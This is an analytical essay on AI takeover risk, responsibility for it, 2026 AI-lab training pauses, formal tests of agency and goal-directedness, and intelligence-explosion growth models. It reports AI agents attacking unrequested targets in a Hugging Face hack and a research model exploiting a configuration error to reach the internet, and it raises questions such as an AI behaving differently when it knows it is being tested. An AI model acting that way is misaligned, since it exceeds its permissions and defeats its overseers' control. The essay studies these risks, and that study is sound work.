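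One way to tell who is planning a takeover attempt is to imagine removing the person. The person did the planning if the attempt then stops or blindly continues with the last instruction, but the machine was planning too if it finds a new route to the same goal. By this test, AI systems have begun to do some of their own planning, unlike Stuxnet. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

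### Who is to blame

Talk of technology's goals is mistaken, and it might also give the people responsible an excuse. If "the system" drove humanity to extinction, then the engineers who built the machines, the investors who paid for them and the politicians who allowed them could say they only did what the system required.

Some people in the industry talk this way. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes someone at OpenAI who writes as roon and says that whatever an organisation's original goal, it ends up "giving more of oneself" to the future of machines. It also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

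Proponents reply that explaining a pattern does not excuse the people in it. If a delivery company sets schedules that its drivers can meet only by speeding, the schedules explain why so many of them speed, and a new driver would probably speed too. But a speeding driver who kills a pedestrian is still to blame, and because the schedules encouraged the speeding, so are the managers who wrote them.

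A driver might answer that someone else would have taken the job and driven just as fast. If so, refusing would have made little difference to the number of accidents, but this driver would not have killed anyone. This excuse is better for someone with no real alternative than for an executive who could resign without hardship. It doesn't excuse people who can change the schedule for everyone. In Critch's stories, those people would include legislators, regulators and diplomats, and his account makes their inaction easier to see.

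Blame is a limited remedy, however. Punishing one driver leaves the schedule in place. Millions of customers and small investors may each contribute so little that blaming them achieves nothing. For prevention, it is often more useful to ask who could still change the outcome and what they would have to give up to do so.

Amodei's position shows why the two kinds of explanation need separating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He can hardly be at fault for not bringing about a pause if it is infeasible, but calling it undesirable is a judgement about benefits, risks and authoritarian states, and others can hold him to it.

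### Pauses and promises in 2026

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 offers a modest test of whether people control what these companies do. If competition alone decided, no leading company would accept a costly delay that its rivals did not share, but if people decide, some companies should accept such delays because they judge the risk too high.

In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. People wrote and withdrew the pledge, but the condition they added shows how much their rivals' progress mattered to them.

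Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, reports Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic still acted against its competitive interest just after weakening its promise. But it was ahead at the time, so this doesn't show what it would have done if it had been behind.

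The summer pauses followed incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training continued. It also reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

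In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model and cites that decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) as an example of pacing its releases.

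These decisions show that managers can interrupt even very valuable work. They are weaker evidence that managers can resist competitive pressure, because a company whose software breaks into other companies' computers has selfish reasons to stop and repair it, just as an airline that grounds its planes after a crash protects its business as well as its passengers.

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is more informative because Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has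 also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Tech Trenches questions how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. It had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access like that of employees, which might make later delays easier to check.

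The length of the wait also suggests a compromise. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic chose to wait 14. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race with other companies. Anthropic could have other reasons for a shorter first trial, and Amodei says the period may grow. Still, a short wait is what one would expect if people can choose to go more slowly than their rivals, but only slightly.

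Many people in the industry describe their situation this way. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development until researchers can better understand and monitor the models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be, and President Trump opposes broad restrictions. If no limits follow, it will be partly because identifiable people decided against them.

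People can also try to use competition for their own ends. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Both effects could be real, and we can't tell from the recruits' comments which is larger.

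How much people need to steer AI development depends on how long safety work will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, companies that can delay for a few weeks have shown much less control than the problem requires.

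Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safeguards by January. If it did so for many months while a competitor released better models and took its customers, that would be much stronger evidence of human steering than any of the pauses in 2026, especially if Anthropic's investors kept the same managers in charge.

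## What separates an agent from other optimising processes

Managers who steer a company act for the sake of some result. Whether the company, the market or the technology around them does so too depends on what counts as acting for a result. Researchers have proposed tests that range from loose to strict. A system passes the loosest if it keeps arriving at the same few end states. It passes a stricter one if knowing its supposed goal helps an observer predict what it does. It passes the strictest only if it would have behaved differently had the effects of its actions been different.

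### Reaching the same end from many starting points

Flint's definition, by which a marble in a bowl is an optimising system, uses two sets of configurations. The system starts somewhere in a large set *B*, the basin of attraction, and tends to move into a small part of it, the target set *T*. It still tends to reach *T* after a disturbance, as long as the disturbance leaves it inside the basin. Mathematicians who study how systems change over time call such a target set an attractor.

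An old method for finding the square root of 2 starts with any positive guess, divides 2 by it, averages the result with the guess, and repeats the process with that average. A first guess of 10 gives 5.1, then about 2.75, 1.74, 1.44 and 1.41. A first guess of 1 gives 1.5, then about 1.42 and 1.41. If somebody changes the current guess to 50 halfway through, the calculation takes longer but reaches the same answer. The basin is the set of all positive numbers, and the target set contains only the positive square root of 2. Negative guesses are outside the basin because they lead to the negative root.

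A tree also fits the definition. A seed can grow into a mature tree in many different soils, and a tree that loses a branch can grow another. But a tree can't be divided into an optimiser and a thing being optimised, as a builder and a house can, because its roots, trunk and leaves both do the work of growing and are the result. Flint therefore applies the definition to whole systems.

Flint's account is less helpful to someone who wants to know which part of a dangerous system to change because, as Kenton and colleagues object, it leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggests also looking for redirectability. Turning a thermostat's dial makes a heated room settle at a different temperature, for example, but no similar adjustment would make a tree grow into a bridge. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this identifies the agent, because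 changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. Removing the heater would also change the room's temperature, although we wouldn't say that the heater chooses the temperature.

Flint's definition is also broad enough to cover a cup of coffee, which approaches room temperature whether it starts hot or iced, and an epidemic, which may infect most of a population from almost any first case. Epidemics can kill millions, so a system can meet the definition and be very dangerous without planning anything.

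### When a goal predicts better than a guess

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as having beliefs and desires when this is a good way to predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but it is much easier to work out which move would help it win. According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition.

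MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a goal the system might have and write it as a utility function.
2. For each level of success, from the worst possible to the best, work out how a system would behave if it achieved that level and were otherwise as random as possible. The randomness avoids further assumptions about its habits.
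3. Find the level of success whose predictions best match what the system does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of an observer who gives every option the same probability.

For a single choice, the behaviour in step 2 has a simple form. The probability of an option *a* with utility *u*(*a*) is

*P*(*a*) = exp(β*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*b*)),

where the sum covers all the options *b*. The number β represents competence. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the system picks the best option more reliably.

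Suppose a mouse stands between two squares and can see which one contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes to it 90% of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of −1. The best-fitting β is then the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which gives a predicted probability of 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9. An observer who guesses blindly gives each side a probability of 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, the improvement is

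0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531.

Knowing the goal saves about 0.53 bits per choice, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that went there half the time would score 0. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate 0.19 using natural logarithms, which is about 0.28 bits.

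Small improvements in prediction add up over many choices. Going to the cheese in nine trials out of ten is about 40 times more probable for a mouse with a 90% chance of going there on each trial than for one that moves at random.

This does not prove that the mouse wants the cheese. A weighted coin that lands heads 90% of the time gets the same score for the "goal" of landing heads. The score measures how much better the goal predicts behaviour than blind guessing does, without comparing the goal with other explanations. The coin's weighting predicts its behaviour just as well as the goal does.

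The score also depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose the cheese is on the left 90% of the time and the mouse always turns left without looking. This mouse also reaches the cheese 90% of the time and scores 0.53 bits. If the experimenter puts the cheese on each side equally often, its score falls to zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score can change with circumstances. Even two nearly identical systems can score very differently if one early difference leads them into different situations.

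A high score for goal-directedness may reflect a means and not a final goal. Suppose a company's decisions affect its survival only through its bank balance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the company must then appear at least as goal-directed towards its bank balance as towards its survival. This helps anyone watching for danger, because a system working towards a result due next week should already show signs of it tomorrow. But the score can't be used to tell whether the company wants the money for its own sake.

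Success at an easy goal is weak evidence of agency. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind. When they enlarged the region that counted as success from the smallest size to the next, the goal-directedness score of the best strategy for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 21.4, because more strategies did well. Success at a very broad goal, such as the survival that Haff attributes to the technosphere, is weak evidence for the same reason.

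A goal can also be defined too narrowly. Any system that behaves predictably gets the highest score for goal-directedness if its supposed goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals, and Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese or believe that the cheese is on the other side. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0.53 bits both to a mouse that seeks the cheese 90% of the time and to one that avoids it 90% of the time, because both behave equally far from chance.

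Calculating the score requires testing different strategies in the system's environment. Researchers can do this with a simulated mouse, but nobody can rerun the world economy with a different strategy. Any score for the economy would have to come from a model of it, and would be only as accurate as that model.

### What the system would have done otherwise

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A mouse that always turns left fails this test, because it would still turn left if the cheese were moved to the right.

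In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slides in the direction it chose 75% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is in the right square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Setting off to the right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and setting off to the left gives it a 30% chance. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, these chances are reversed. If the mouse learns about the change and starts setting off to the left, this is evidence that it had been choosing its direction because of where that direction led.

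Formally, let *m* stand for the way the mouse's choice affects its position, and π for the rule by which it chooses. The experimenters set *m* themselves, which they write as do(*m*), and compare π under do(*m*₁) with π under do(*m*₂). If π differs, they make two further checks to find out why:

- They cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.
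- They cut every link between the mouse's choice and what happens afterwards. If the mouse still responds, then something other than the consequences of its choice was affecting its behaviour.

The test is fair only if the system can find out about the change. A company whose customers have become more sensitive to price will keep charging the old price until it notices, even if it sets its prices to make a profit.

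Levine describes a thermostat that fails because it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder still. If the thermostat's designers had known about the air conditioner, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

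"Discovering Agents" (2022) concludes that when an AI system learns from rewards, the training process is part of the agent, and the finished policy is generally not an agent by itself. This is because the trained system usually follows a fixed policy and would need retraining to cope with a change in what its actions do. That conclusion fits systems that cannot find out about a change after training, but an AI agent that runs on a language model can read about it. If a user tells a flight-booking agent that an airline's "confirm" button now cancels the booking, a competent agent should look for another way to book, even though nobody has altered the underlying model.

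MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the causal test, criticise it for requiring the experimenter to label some variables as mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary events, such as the mouse's position. They show that a mouse can count as an agent in a model with these labels but not in a model of the same situation without them. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no verdict because they think agency comes in degrees. But they accept that their own score has trouble with changed circumstances. They suggest that measuring it under deliberate changes like those of Kenton and colleagues might help, so the two methods may work best together.

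Adapting to many changes is harder than adapting to one. Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that do nearly as well as possible across a wide range of changes. In his example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden trait of the patient determines which one works. The experimenters gradually raise the probability that a patient has the trait, and tell the agent each time. They can infer the effectiveness it assigns to each treatment from the point at which it switches. By repeating this procedure, they can reconstruct a model of the causes and effects that matter to the agent's goal.

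The theorem requires some technical conditions, and the agent's choices must not change the surroundings that determine its score. It doesn't show whether or how the agent stores such a model. Still, a system that adapts this widely behaves as if it knew what depends on what, possibly including what people would have to do to stop it.

### Six systems compared

Nobody has run these tests on all the systems in the table below, so the verdicts are judgements about what would probably happen.

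| System | Does it keep reaching the same end states? | Does a goal help to predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. | Not usefully. Gravity predicts its path at least as well. | No. It would roll down even if a shredder stood at the bottom. |
| Thermostat | Yes, together with the heater and the room. | A little, but its simple switching rule predicts it just as well. | Not alone. With an air conditioner attached, it chills the room. Its designers would have adapted it. |
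| Tree | Yes. It matures in many soils and regrows lost branches. | Somewhat. "It seeks light" predicts which way a shoot will bend. | Mostly no. A shoot may bend towards a lamp too dim to feed it. |
| Competitive market | Often. Prices tend to settle again after a small shock. | Little, once an observer knows the goals of the buyers and sellers. | Not as a whole. The buyers and sellers adapt to effects on themselves. |
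| Corporation | Often. It replaces staff and suppliers and returns to profit, though many companies fail. | Yes. Profit can predict that it will close a factory, whoever signs the order. | Yes. It changes its prices when it learns that customers respond differently. |
| AI agent given a task | Usually, if the task is within its abilities. It looks for another flight when the first is full. | Yes. The task predicts its next steps far better than anyone could from its billions of internal numbers. | Often, if it can find out about the change. |

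Dennett's informal standard of usefulness is stricter than the measure in the case of the ball. If someone treats the ball's direction as a choice and a low position as its goal, the ball gets the highest score on the measure, because it always goes downhill. But a physicist learns nothing new from the supposed goal, and Dennett's standard depends on which other predictions are available.

A market is harder to distinguish from an agent. Economists have shown that under ideal conditions, a competitive market maximises the total gains from trade, so it behaves as if that were its goal. The difference appears when conditions are not ideal, such as when many boats fish the same waters and begin to exhaust the stock. A single agent acting for the whole industry would hold back so that it could keep fishing in later years. But each boat's owner does better by continuing, because the other boats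 would take any fish the owner left behind. To predict the overfishing, an observer has to look at the owners' separate goals, because a goal belonging to the whole market would imply restraint.

A market could still be an agent. If the owners set up a body that monitored the stock and enforced quotas, the industry as a whole might pass the causal test. It would then resemble a corporation more than an ordinary market.

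The "yes" for the corporation could apply to the company itself or to the people who run it. Which of them is the agent depends on the conditions for group agency.

### Intelligence as a separate question

A system can be an agent without being very intelligent, if intelligence means the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many settings. A chess program selects its moves for their results, and may do so skilfully, but it can only play chess.

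The ball, the tree and the thermostat are not intelligent in this sense. The ball has one kind of end state. The tree can grow in many soils and seasons, but only into a tree of its own species. The thermostat has many settings, but they are all temperatures.

People use markets to obtain a wide range of goods, including coffee, insulin and steel, in rich and poor countries and in war and peace. But the buyers supply the goals, and a market does little for people who cannot pay. By this definition, one could call a market intelligent although it is not an agent, or say that markets make the people who use them more capable. Either way, a market's range is not evidence that it has goals of its own.

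A large corporation can develop a drug, fight a lawsuit and open a factory abroad, and it can hire people with skills it lacks. It can therefore almost certainly do a wider range of things than any one employee.

The range of tasks an AI agent can do depends on the model it runs on. Levine notes that the first chatbots only responded to prompts, while later systems browse the web, write and run code and carry out complex projects. He reports that in one set of software tasks, AI systems by May 2026 succeeded about half the time at those that take a skilled person about sixteen hours. This is evidence of considerable ability at software work, but much weaker evidence of ability at other work, such as running a farm.

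The argument that an artificial agent could cause human extinction requires the system to have a wide range of abilities as well as agency. A narrow agent might pursue its goal without limit and still be unable to prevent someone from unplugging it.

### Whether agency is a fact about the system

Each of these tests requires someone to choose a target set, a supposed goal or a list of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure. In their view, a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system, and someone else could reasonably choose another model.

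Their most convincing argument is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal, some broader than others. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, protein or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can narrow this down by swapping the cheese for another piece or by feeding the mouse first, but each experiment excludes only some of the descriptions. The problem gets worse with larger systems. The goals of profit, revenue, a high share price and survival would each predict much of what a company does.

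Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are weaker. They imagine a mouse in a world with no cheese, where every strategy is equally good, and argue that wandering about becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They acknowledge that the measure gives a score of zero here, which seems sensible when the mouse has had no chance to show what it is after.

They also describe two mice choosing at the same time, each trying to anticipate the other. In such cases, the necessary calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious obstacle to measuring the goals of competing companies. But a quantity can have a definite value even if it is too hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

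Looking inside a system may not avoid these choices. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They argue that a system can implement the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals can't be distinguished from the inside. This is limited evidence, because the networks only sorted artificial data and hardly had goals in any rich sense. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that a different program might have found a pattern.

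List argues that successfully explaining something's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals is evidence that it is an agent, but isn't what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but doesn't give them the ability. List keeps Dennett's test, on which being an agent just means that treating the thing as an agent works. Dennett's account seems to make agency depend on the observer, and List rejects that conclusion.

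He compares agency to gravity. People have good reason to believe in gravity because it explains so well how physical things behave. By the same reasoning, a system is probably an agent if nobody can explain it well without treating it as one.

List thinks that a system can be explained by its goals even if it also has a mechanical explanation. When a committee member raises an arm to vote, a neuroscientist could describe the neurons involved, but the intention to vote "yes" explains the action better. Without that intention, the arm would have stayed down, but it could still have gone up if the neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern. Similarly, an engineer may understand an AI system better through its goals than through its billions of calculations. List's argument is close to the causal test, since both depend on what would have happened otherwise.

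The comparison with gravity supports the claim that agency exists better than it supports claims about an agent's particular goal. Physicists who measure the same two bodies get the same gravitational pull, but two observers of the same company may attribute different goals to it and still make almost the same predictions. They would then have reason to be unsure which goal the company has, but little reason to doubt that it adjusts its actions based on the results.

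It is also unclear who must find an explanation indispensable. A chess player facing a computer can hardly explain its moves without assuming that it is trying to win, but a programmer with the code and plenty of time might manage without that assumption. List could reply that even the programmer would miss something by ignoring the program's aim, such as the fact that two quite different calculations both defend the king.

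A result can depend on a choice of description without being subjective. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another moving train, but everyone who measures it correctly from the platform gets the same answer. Kenton and colleagues similarly accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a model includes. In one of their examples, an AI system has one part that acts and another that estimates how good each action would be. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different aims, a coarser model contains only one agent, and both models are accurate.

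However, physicists can convert a speed measured from the platform into the speed measured from the other train. Researchers have no comparable general rule for converting one description of an agent into another, so Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is still partly valid. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and recommend using realistic simulations to observe how a system's behaviour develops around other agents. They do not claim that measures of goal-directedness are useless.

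If they are right, some disputes about technology matter much less. Haff's claim that the technosphere has a purpose, and Land's that capitalism is an intelligence, would be proposals about how to describe those systems. The view that only people and institutions are really agents would be undermined too, since treating a market as an agent might be unhelpful but could not be simply false. Critch's position would be affected least, since he already declines to call competitive processes agents.

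Disputes about what a system would do survive, because people can investigate them without agreeing on what an agent is:

- If governments banned fully automated companies, would the economy find its way back to automation?
- Would an AI system behave differently in a safety test if it learned what the test was for?
- If automated production began to ruin the air, would the companies respond before people forced them to?
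- Would an economy that no longer needed people leave them enough land and water to live on?

The answers to these questions also matter more for prevention than whether a system is called an agent, because they affect whether people can learn to control it by trial and error.

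## Whether self-reinforcement amounts to pursuing a goal

Self-reinforcing growth and steering towards an outcome can each occur without the other. An economy might return to automation after a ban simply because automated firms grow faster than others, yet an observer could easily conclude that the economy was aiming at automation. Readers of the extinction argument could easily make the same mistake, because the system it describes both reinforces its own growth and steers towards an outcome.

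### Three laws of growth

In the simplest kind of self-reinforcing growth, a thing grows in proportion to its size. If *x* is the size and *r* is a constant, the rate of change is

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*.

Bacteria in fresh broth double in number at roughly regular intervals, because each cell divides at the same pace however many others there are.

Growth can also be faster than proportional, as in d*x*/d*t* = *cx*², where *c* is another constant. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. The human population grew roughly this way for centuries, until its growth slowed in the second half of the twentieth century.

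If the surroundings can support only a certain size *K*, a common formula for growth is d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*). The growth rate is nearly proportional to *x* while *x* is small and falls to zero as *x* approaches *K*. Bacteria in a sealed flask follow this pattern for a while as their food runs short.

The table starts each process at a size of 100, with *r* = 0.1 per year, *c* = 0.001 and *K* = 1,000.

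| Growth law | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 111 | 165 | 246 | 739 |
| Faster than proportional | 111 | 200 | 1,000 | Infinite after 10 years |
| With a ceiling of 1,000 | 109 | 155 | 215 | 451 |

After a year, the three processes are very hard to tell apart by measurement, but after nine years one is more than four times the size of the others.

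Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the second formula must fail before its tenth year. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) quotes an early example of this reasoning from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Computing speed was doubling every two years, and Yudkowsky asked what would happen once AIs running on those computers did the research. After two years they would run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. All the doublings together would take four years. Yudkowsky estimated the date as 2021, and he later repudiated parts of the essay.

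Each of the three formulas gives the next change from the present size and a few constants, with no term for alternative outcomes or for how good one size is compared with another. Pondweed that doubles every week will cover a pond and then die back for lack of light and nutrients. A gardener growing it to sell would thin it out before then, because they can compare a full pond with a half-full one.

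The formulas also show that growth and persistence have different causes. If someone removes half of a population that grows in proportion to its size, the rest keeps growing but stays at half of what the population would have been. A population with a ceiling recovers, ending near 1,000 whether it starts at 100 or at 2,000, so it is an optimising system by Flint's loose definition. It recovers because the brake on its growth weakens when the population is small and strengthens when it is large. A system that both grows and recovers from setbacks therefore has two mechanisms at work, and neither needs a goal.

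### Wanting growth and being selected for it

An agent may still seek growth because growth serves its goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Selection can also favour whatever grows, as in Critch's competing companies, and the results may look the same from outside.

Suppose a chain of coffee shops has opened twenty shops a year for a decade. Perhaps its owner wants profit, and each new shop has increased it. Or perhaps there were once hundreds of chains with different policies, and banks lent mostly to the fastest-growing ones. The largest chains today would then be the ones that kept opening shops, whatever their owners wanted.

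These explanations lead to different predictions once new shops start taking customers from the chain's existing ones. An owner who wants profit will stop opening shops and may close a few. If selection drives the growth, chains will keep expanding as long as banks lend to fast growers, even if the new shops lose money.

A tumour is a more extreme example. Cells that divide faster leave more descendants, so the tumour can grow until it kills the patient and therefore itself. If the tumour had the goal of surviving and could foresee this result, it would stop growing before that point.

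Selection can also leave behind agents that value growth for its own sake, such as managers whose bonuses depend on the number of shops. They might expand at a loss too. One can identify them by changing what produces growth. If the city limited each chain to fifty shops, these managers would soon look for another way to expand, perhaps by selling coffee in supermarkets. If no one wanted growth, the industry would shift to supermarkets only after some chain happened to try them and outgrew the rest.

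The same test applies to larger systems such as capitalism, which Land describes as a circuit of growth with no purpose except itself. A process shaped by selection alone would fit that description equally well, so capitalism's growth is not evidence that it pursues growth as a goal. Better evidence would be capitalism changing course before its old course had failed, in a way that the separate plans of companies and investors could not explain.

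### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known argument linking growth to intelligence. In 1965 he reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Bostrom later expressed the idea as a formula, which Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restates before criticising it:

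d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and *R* is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Benthall writes *O* = α*I* + β. The term α*I* is the system's own effort, which increases with its intelligence, and the constant β is the effort of outside researchers.

Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, so this example uses invented ones. If intelligence starts at 100, with α = 0.1 and β = 10, the system and its researchers each contribute 10 units of effort.

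Suppose first that recalcitrance stays at 1. Intelligence then grows by 20 units a year at the start, 110 a year once it reaches 1,000, and 1,010 a year once it reaches 10,000, so its growth is very nearly proportional to its size. It reaches about 1,380 after 20 years and about 29,600 after 50.

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = *I*/100, it still starts at 1, and intelligence again grows by 20 units a year at first. The rate falls to 11 units a year when intelligence reaches 1,000, and to 10.1 at 10,000. Growth becomes nearly linear because the system gets better at improving itself exactly as fast as improvement gets harder. Intelligence reaches about 390 after 20 years and 744 after 50.

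Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. A machine could design better machines in both cases, but only constant recalcitrance leads to what Benthall calls an explosion. Benthall suggests a reason to expect rising recalcitrance: a system may find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

Writers also use "explosion" to mean different things. Benthall means growth in proportion to size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that would become infinite in a finite time, like the second law in the table. In Bostrom's formula, that happens if recalcitrance keeps falling in inverse proportion to intelligence.

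The formula gives the same curve whatever the reason for the effort, whether a machine improves itself to make more paperclips or a company improves the machine to sell it. Bostrom needs instrumental convergence to explain why a machine would use its intelligence to improve itself. If people assign it that task, the loop can run even if the machine has no goal of its own that the improvement serves.

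### Limits that thinking cannot remove

Benthall's main objection concerns prediction, which almost any plan requires. He models a predicting machine as one that starts with some beliefs, receives data and updates the beliefs by the rules of probability. Such a machine could improve in four ways, and he argues that it cannot go on improving in any of them by thought alone:

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
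- It could calculate them faster, but only up to the speed its hardware allows.
- It could start from better beliefs. However, those are by definition the beliefs it has before it sees any data, so it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It could get better data. Benthall sets no upper limit on this, but the machine has to interact with the world to do it.

For example, a machine cannot work out exactly how often a new drug causes liver damage by thinking alone. People have to take the drug and be observed, for five years if the damage takes that long to appear. Benthall concludes that a machine cannot greatly improve its predictions by rewriting its own program. It would need faster hardware and better data, which may be easy or hard to get depending on its surroundings. He would therefore focus concern on policies for data access and storage, though he does not claim to have ruled out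 an intelligence explosion.

One weakness of the objection is that a limit may be very far away. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but we can't infer from this how much improvement is still possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods alone cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Goertzel, who thinks Bostrom exaggerates the dangers, nevertheless believes that human brains are nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter that physics allows.

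The need for hardware and data also limits only a machine that can do nothing but think. An AI company can sell a model's work, buy more chips with the revenue and collect data from its customers. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in their model and consider it self-evident that they already operate within AI companies. In some fields, a machine can produce its own data by writing and running programs or checking mathematical proofs, thousands of times a day, without waiting for anyone.

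This reply does not answer a useful part of Benthall's objection. If growth depends on chips, electricity, laboratories and customers, people can withhold what it needs. Growth should also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is more likely, at least at first, in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer, than in messier work. A system that improved quickly at programming might still take years to learn to run a mine without people.

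Slower growth would not make a system safe either. In the example with rising recalcitrance, the system still became more than seven times as intelligent in 50 years. People would have more time to respond, but whether they needed to would depend on what the system did with its intelligence.

### How far AI already improves AI

By 2026 researchers could start putting real numbers into such models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that the result of multiplying three quantities be greater than 1:

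1. how much algorithms improve when research effort increases;
2. how much effective research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. From earlier studies, they take the first quantity to be about 1 and the third to be about 6.5. The second would then have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would make research at least 15% or so more productive.

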